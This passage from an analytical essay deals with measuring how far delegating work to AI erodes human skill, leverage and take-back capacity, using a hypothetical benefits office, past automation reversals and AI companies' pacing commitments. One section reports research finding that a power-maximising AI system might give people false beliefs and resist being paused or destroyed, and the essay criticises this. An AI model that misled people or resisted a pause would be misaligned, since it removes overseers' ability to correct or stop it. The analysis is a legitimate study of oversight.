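Organisations have sometimes reversed automation, and how hard this was seems to depend on whether anyone had kept the skill. Reversal is easiest when it happens quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union challenged the decision at the workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and offered to let the staff keep them. Only weeks had passed, so these workers had lost little or no skill.

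Klarna, too, could still find people to hire when it reversed course. A benefits office might find it harder to recruit people who know its rules, particularly if other offices had automated the same work.

The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s because GPS was easier and more accurate. The US Naval Academy brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the country still had instructors and teaching materials. But only practice at sea, not a course for officers in training, could show that a ship's crew can navigate this way in a crisis.

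A case that didn't involve automation shows how much harder it can be to go back when nobody has kept the skill. In the 2000s the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency succeeded only after years of work and $69 million in extra spending. Its scientists discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity that modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew might not have been enough.

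None of these losses was one-way under the strict definition, because people regained each ability to some degree. The Fogbank loss might still have counted as one-way under the looser, cost-based definition if the material had mattered less. A weapons agency can justify spending tens of millions of dollars to recover one process, but a benefits office probably could not.

Reversals are also a biased sample, because companies announce that they are rehiring but rarely announce that they tried to take work back and failed. The AI systems that Klarna and the bank used in 2024 and 2025 were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so those companies lost less performance by going back than they would today. These cases show that early reversals were possible, but not that later ones will be.

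### Whether early-warning signals can help

Ideally, an assessor would detect a threshold before anyone crossed it. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Because each shock lingers, measurements also vary more, and each one is closer to the one before. *The enrichment paradox* suggests watching for these signs in data on human skills.

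Lambiotte's equation shows where the slowdown comes from. When almost everyone is an expert, m is close to 1. If a few people try AI, the number using it then shrinks at a rate of 0.8 × (1 − b) each time people reconsider. With weekly reconsideration, the time it takes for half of the extra AI use to disappear is:

| Value of AI, b | Time for half the extra AI use to disappear |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 days |
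| 0.90 | 9 weeks |
| 0.99 | 87 weeks |

As b approaches the threshold at 1, recovery becomes extremely slow. The best field evidence that such slowing can give advance warning comes from an experiment in a small American lake. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish and reported in 2011 that they had detected warning signs more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

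An assessor who detects slower recovery learns that a change may be close, but not whether people could undo it. If people in Lambiotte's model never lost any skill, the equation near the threshold would be the same and recovery would slow down in the same way, yet the change would be fully reversible. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues showed more generally in 2013 that slower recovery also precedes transitions that are smooth and harmless.

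False alarms can also come from how researchers choose their cases. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the runs that collapsed by chance. The usual warning signs often appeared in those runs. Looking back only at organisations that lost a skill could produce the same false alarms, so researchers would also need to examine organisations that kept theirs.

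Even a fairly good signal would produce many false alarms if few offices were near a threshold. Suppose 5 out of 100 offices are near one, and the signal goes off in 80% of those and 20% of the others. It would correctly flag 4 offices and wrongly flag 19, so only about one alarm in six would be right.

Some tipping points come without warning. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen found no warning signals in ice-core records before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them. A sudden shock can also push an organisation across a threshold that it was not slowly approaching. The temporary discount in Lambiotte's model is one such shock, and losing most of an office's experts in one round of redundancies would be another. If random fluctuations cause the early collapse in *The enrichment paradox*, that collapse might also come without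 much warning.

Infrequent measurement is another obstacle. An assessor would need measurements at least every few days, over a period with many small shocks, to see recovery times lengthen from 12 days to 9 weeks. PISA takes place every three or four years, and few employers test their staff's unaided skill even once a year.

The benefits office could still record how long its caseworkers take to clear the backlog after each short outage. If that time grew from two days to six over a year, with a similar number of claims waiting each time, the office would be getting worse at working without the system. That would be reason enough to investigate the cause, even though the office could not tell from the increase whether a tipping point was near.

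## Combining the measures and setting a limit

If recovery took longer after each outage, the benefits office would have a reason to investigate, but not a rule for when to stop delegating. To set that rule, the office has to know how its measures affect each other, because a change that looks safe by one measure can make another worse.

### How one loss can lead to the next

A rising decision share can reduce take-back capacity, since caseworkers who decide fewer claims get less practice. The size of the reduction depends on who decides the remaining claims. If deciding 25 claims a month keeps a caseworker in practice, the 1,000 claims that people still decide each month after four years could keep 40 caseworkers in practice. The office has four practised caseworkers because eight of its staff only approve recommendations.

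Capacity can also decline outside the office. MIT describes an economic model in which accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn, which erodes the knowledge a community shares. In this model, modestly accurate AI makes people better off on balance, but very accurate AI can make them worse off, and shared knowledge has a tipping point. An office that plans to restore lost capacity by hiring depends on others to have trained the recruits.

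Capacity in turn supports leverage. Suppose the supplier doubles its fee and the minister threatens to return to making decisions by hand. After two years, the office could make that change before its provisional payments ran out, so the supplier has a reason to compromise. After four years, the office could no longer do it in time, and a supplier that knows this can ignore the threat unless the office could switch to a competitor.

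Leverage then protects the authority to take work back. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier may ask to remove the clause that lets the office leave at short notice, and an office with no alternative may have to agree. Without that clause, the office has more difficulty returning claims to people, so staff get even less practice. The loop can also work in people's favour. In 2024, American dockworkers used their leverage to win limits on the machines that threatened it.

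None of these links is automatic. Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation able to oversee its AI systems may still not do it, because of the cost or through negligence. The measures can therefore move apart:

| Case | AI's decision share | Leverage | Take-back capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides 94% of claims and 25 caseworkers stay in practice | High | Low for the caseworkers | High |
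| Caseworkers decide every claim, but an AI system could replace them in a day | Zero | Low for the caseworkers | High |
| AI decides only emergency payments, and only the supplier can open the records | Low | Low for the office | Low |
| A government controls the chips AI needs, but its officials can no longer do AI's work | High | High for the government | Low |

Averaging the three columns would hide what matters in each case. The government in the last row could get a lot from an AI company in a negotiation, but its leverage would be useless in a technical failure because there would be nobody to bargain with.

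### Replacing the measures with one number

Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop a single measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treating power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. They want AI systems to choose actions that tend to increase this measure, without having to learn what any particular person wants. The measure extends an earlier one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

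The calculation has four stages:

1. **One goal.** For each goal a person might have, C is the probability that they attain it, reduced if it takes a long time. C takes account of human error and of what the AI system will do.
2. **One person.** Individual power is I = log₂(sum of C² over all goals), in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has 3 bits. Someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0, and someone whose two possible outcomes depend on a coin toss has −1.
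3. **Everyone now.** The population's power is P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people), where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful.
4. **Everyone over time.** The last stage combines P across future moments and possible futures. It gives less weight to later moments and penalises both uneven power over time and uncertainty.

The third stage is a strong safeguard against inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, it falls to about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last bit outweighs any gain to seven others who started with one bit each.

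A simpler method, adding people's power together, has had mixed results. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examined 106 simulated layouts in which an AI assistant had disempowered a bystander while empowering its user. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's power, the bystander gained power in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user did worse overall. The experiment used a different measure of power, but it shows that combining people's power into one score does not remove the conflict between them.

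For an assessor, the main weakness of Heitzig and Potham's number is that it counts power people have only because AI helps them. Someone who can attain eight goals with an AI system but only one without it scores 3 bits while the system works, the same as someone who can attain all eight alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by making the system assume a small chance that it will stop working or turn against people. The score would then reflect dependence, but somebody would have to choose how large that chance should be.

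The number also reflects little of what people can achieve collectively. Its estimate of what one person can achieve averages over everything other people might want. If a caseworker could stop the office by striking with 99 colleagues, that would raise the caseworker's number only slightly, because the calculation does not assume that the colleagues want the same thing. Heitzig and Potham mention that power could also be defined for groups, but their measure does not do this.

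The score also depends on which possible goals are listed. If the list contained fifty variations on receiving a payment and only one goal of winning an appeal, a system could raise the score by offering more kinds of payment while appeals became useless.

### When the system has a reason to mislead people or refuse a pause

Heitzig and Potham report that a system following their measure might behave badly in several ways. It might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them achieve more goals. For instance, people who wrongly expect everyone else to cooperate may cooperate themselves and all do better. The system might also gain more power than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

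They also expect the system to prevent people from destroying it, because that would permanently end its help. It would usually let people pause it, but not if they relied on it too much or paused it too often. In one numerical example, people have 100 units of power while the system runs and 90 while it is paused. If there is also a real chance that they would destroy it, the system keeps the pause button working only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in eleven.

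The true limit may be much stricter. The proof uses the number of bits itself in a step where the measure's formula uses a power of two. With that formula, and with ξ and the matching setting for time both at 1, the system prefers a working pause button to none only if the probability of a pause is below roughly 1/(2ᵈ − 1), where d is the number of bits its help adds. That limit is one in seven for a system that adds 3 bits and about one in a thousand for one that adds 10. Such a system would therefore resist a pause most when people were least able to manage without it.

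Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases their measure of human power. But people may want to pause a system because they suspect its estimate of their power is wrong, and in that case the estimate does not justify refusing. Heitzig and Potham warn that a flawed model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. They have analysed it only in simple theoretical situations.

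They also consider using the number as a limit instead of a target, so that a system could do other work provided long-term human power did not fall. This might be safer, though they note that the condition may sometimes be impossible to meet. A more basic problem for a benefits office is that it has no way to calculate the number, although it can count practised caseworkers.

### Limits that researchers have proposed

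Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary by area, to reflect what makes decisions there legitimate and reversible. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. On a five-member appeals panel that needs four votes, two human members ensure that every winning group includes a person, but people would need four seats to overturn a refusal without AI support. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

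Another option is to require practice without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low. *The enrichment paradox* simulates mandatory practice for a population whose AI system is 90% as capable as human experts:

| Tasks people must do without AI | Human capability that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
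| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper highlights the 20% rule, but only the 40% rule keeps capability above the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. These figures and the threshold are both hypothetical, so the figures are a poor basis for choosing a percentage.

A percentage may be the wrong kind of rule. If the benefits office had to decide 20% of its claims by hand, it could give all 2,000 claims to 20 full-time caseworkers and still have fewer than the 25 it needs for a recovery. About 6% would be enough if the claims were shared among 25 people. A rule that specified how many people must pass an unaided test would serve the purpose better.

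Tested exit plans, like those that European financial firms must have, come closest to measuring take-back capacity directly. For them to work as a limit, failing the test must have a consequence. For example, an organisation that fails might have to stop delegating more work until it passes.

### AI companies publish figures without saying when they would act

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing metrics on the automation of their research, but that neither had proposed levels that would trigger limits. According to one of OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Without a trigger level, a reader can't tell whether a ratio of 5 or 10 would be a reason to slow down.

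OpenAI has called for requiring AI companies to disclose such progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also paused some training work while it strengthened security and monitoring, but it did this in response to what it called the "Hugging Face incident", not because a metric had reached a preset level.

Anthropic has since adopted a different kind of limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main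 training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

A waiting period of any length does not fill the gap that Bodkin and colleagues identified, because it does not depend on the level of automation. It would be 14 days whether Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research or 80%. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have named a level of automation at which it would slow down or stop.

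Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for automated AI research. One objected that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. That is a fair criticism of a limit on the share of code that AI writes, which is easy to check but is a weak indicator of control. The criticism applies less to a limit based on whether staff can explain their own systems, which is why Bodkin and colleagues propose stopping work when staff fail a comprehension audit.

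A company that waited for full automation would probably act too late. METR criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A limit tied to a benchmark also can't be used to detect further progress once AI systems saturate that benchmark. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results on one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later.

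### Working back from the harm

The benefits office can set a limit more easily because it knows which harm it wants to prevent. If the AI system fails permanently, claimants must not run out of money before people can resume the work. The staffing calculation showed that preventing this requires 25 practised caseworkers.

The office has to act before it is down to 25 practised caseworkers, because it will keep losing them while it reacts. Suppose it counts them every three months and needs another three months to approve a change and return enough claims to people to stop the decline. Over the first two years it lost 60, or 2.5 a month. At that rate, it could lose another 15 in those six months.

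It must also allow for a wrong count. How large the allowance should be depends on the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. Suppose that stopping the decline costs $200,000, whether or not it proves necessary, and that having too few caseworkers in a breakdown would cost $4 million. The office should act if:

probability of having too few × cost of having too few > cost of acting

If a breakdown were certain, that would be any probability above 5%. If the office's counts are typically wrong by about three people in either direction, an allowance of five keeps the risk at about that level. The full calculation is then:

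action level = harm limit + losses during the delay + allowance for error = 25 + 15 + 5 = 45

The allowance could be smaller if a breakdown were less likely, but an irreversible loss would justify a larger one. No allowance protects against a sudden drop. If managers can dismiss 30 caseworkers in one afternoon, the office also needs a rule that no single decision may take the number below 25.

Combining measures involves the same trade-off. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics because each has weaknesses that others can offset. They would be especially concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work rose at the same time. Suppose two independent warning signs each give a false alarm 10% of the time and miss a real problem 20% of the time. An office that acts on either sign will have false alarms 19% of the time and miss 4% of problems.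 If it waits for both, it will have false alarms 1% of the time but miss 36% of problems. A sensible compromise is to run a small check when any one sign appears, such as an unannounced day when staff make decisions by hand, and to take major action only if that check fails.

### The office's results

| | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of claims | 0% | 50% | 90% |
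| Monthly decisions a full strike could stop | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Practised caseworkers (act at 45, harm limit 25) | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Time to return to human work (limit 9 months) | None needed | 6 months | 18 months |
| Result | Safe | Still safe, but must act | Too late to prevent harm in a sudden failure |

The measures conflict most after two years. A 50% share looks moderate, and the office could still return to human work in time, but it has already passed its action level. If the office takes three months to stop the decline and loses 2.5 caseworkers a month until then, it will be left with about 32 caseworkers.

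The strike figures are upper limits, because they don't show how quickly the AI system could replace the strikers.

After four years, training would take too long to protect claimants from a sudden failure. Until training is finished, the office could reduce the harm in other ways, such as setting aside enough money for 18 months of provisional payments or signing a standby contract with a second supplier.

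### What an AI system could know about a single task

Suppose the office now asks an AI system to take over the last 100 claims, which four caseworkers decide unaided. With access to the office's records, the system could work out that its share would rise from 90% to 91%. This small increase would end the last regular practice anyone in the office gets.

The system might discover this from staffing records, if it had them and had a reason to look. The records would not show how well the four caseworkers work without the system, or whether retired colleagues would come back. The system could measure its accuracy on closed claims, which would show whether it could do the task but not whether people could resume it.

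It would have even less information about leverage. It could read the supplier's contract and find the notice period, but not what the supplier would concede in a dispute or whether the union was planning a strike. Other offices might be making the same request on the same day, and a system that sees only one office's request could not add them up. The total matters because, as Boudreaux told RAND, each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, while thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

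The system could still ask before it acts. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, people give the wrong order 10% of the time, and a system that follows their measure asks for confirmation once before it does something irreversible. Asking the same manager to confirm would catch a slip, but not a mistake caused by something the manager doesn't know. The system would do better to ask whoever is responsible for the exit plan how many people could still decide these claims without the system, and when someone last checked.
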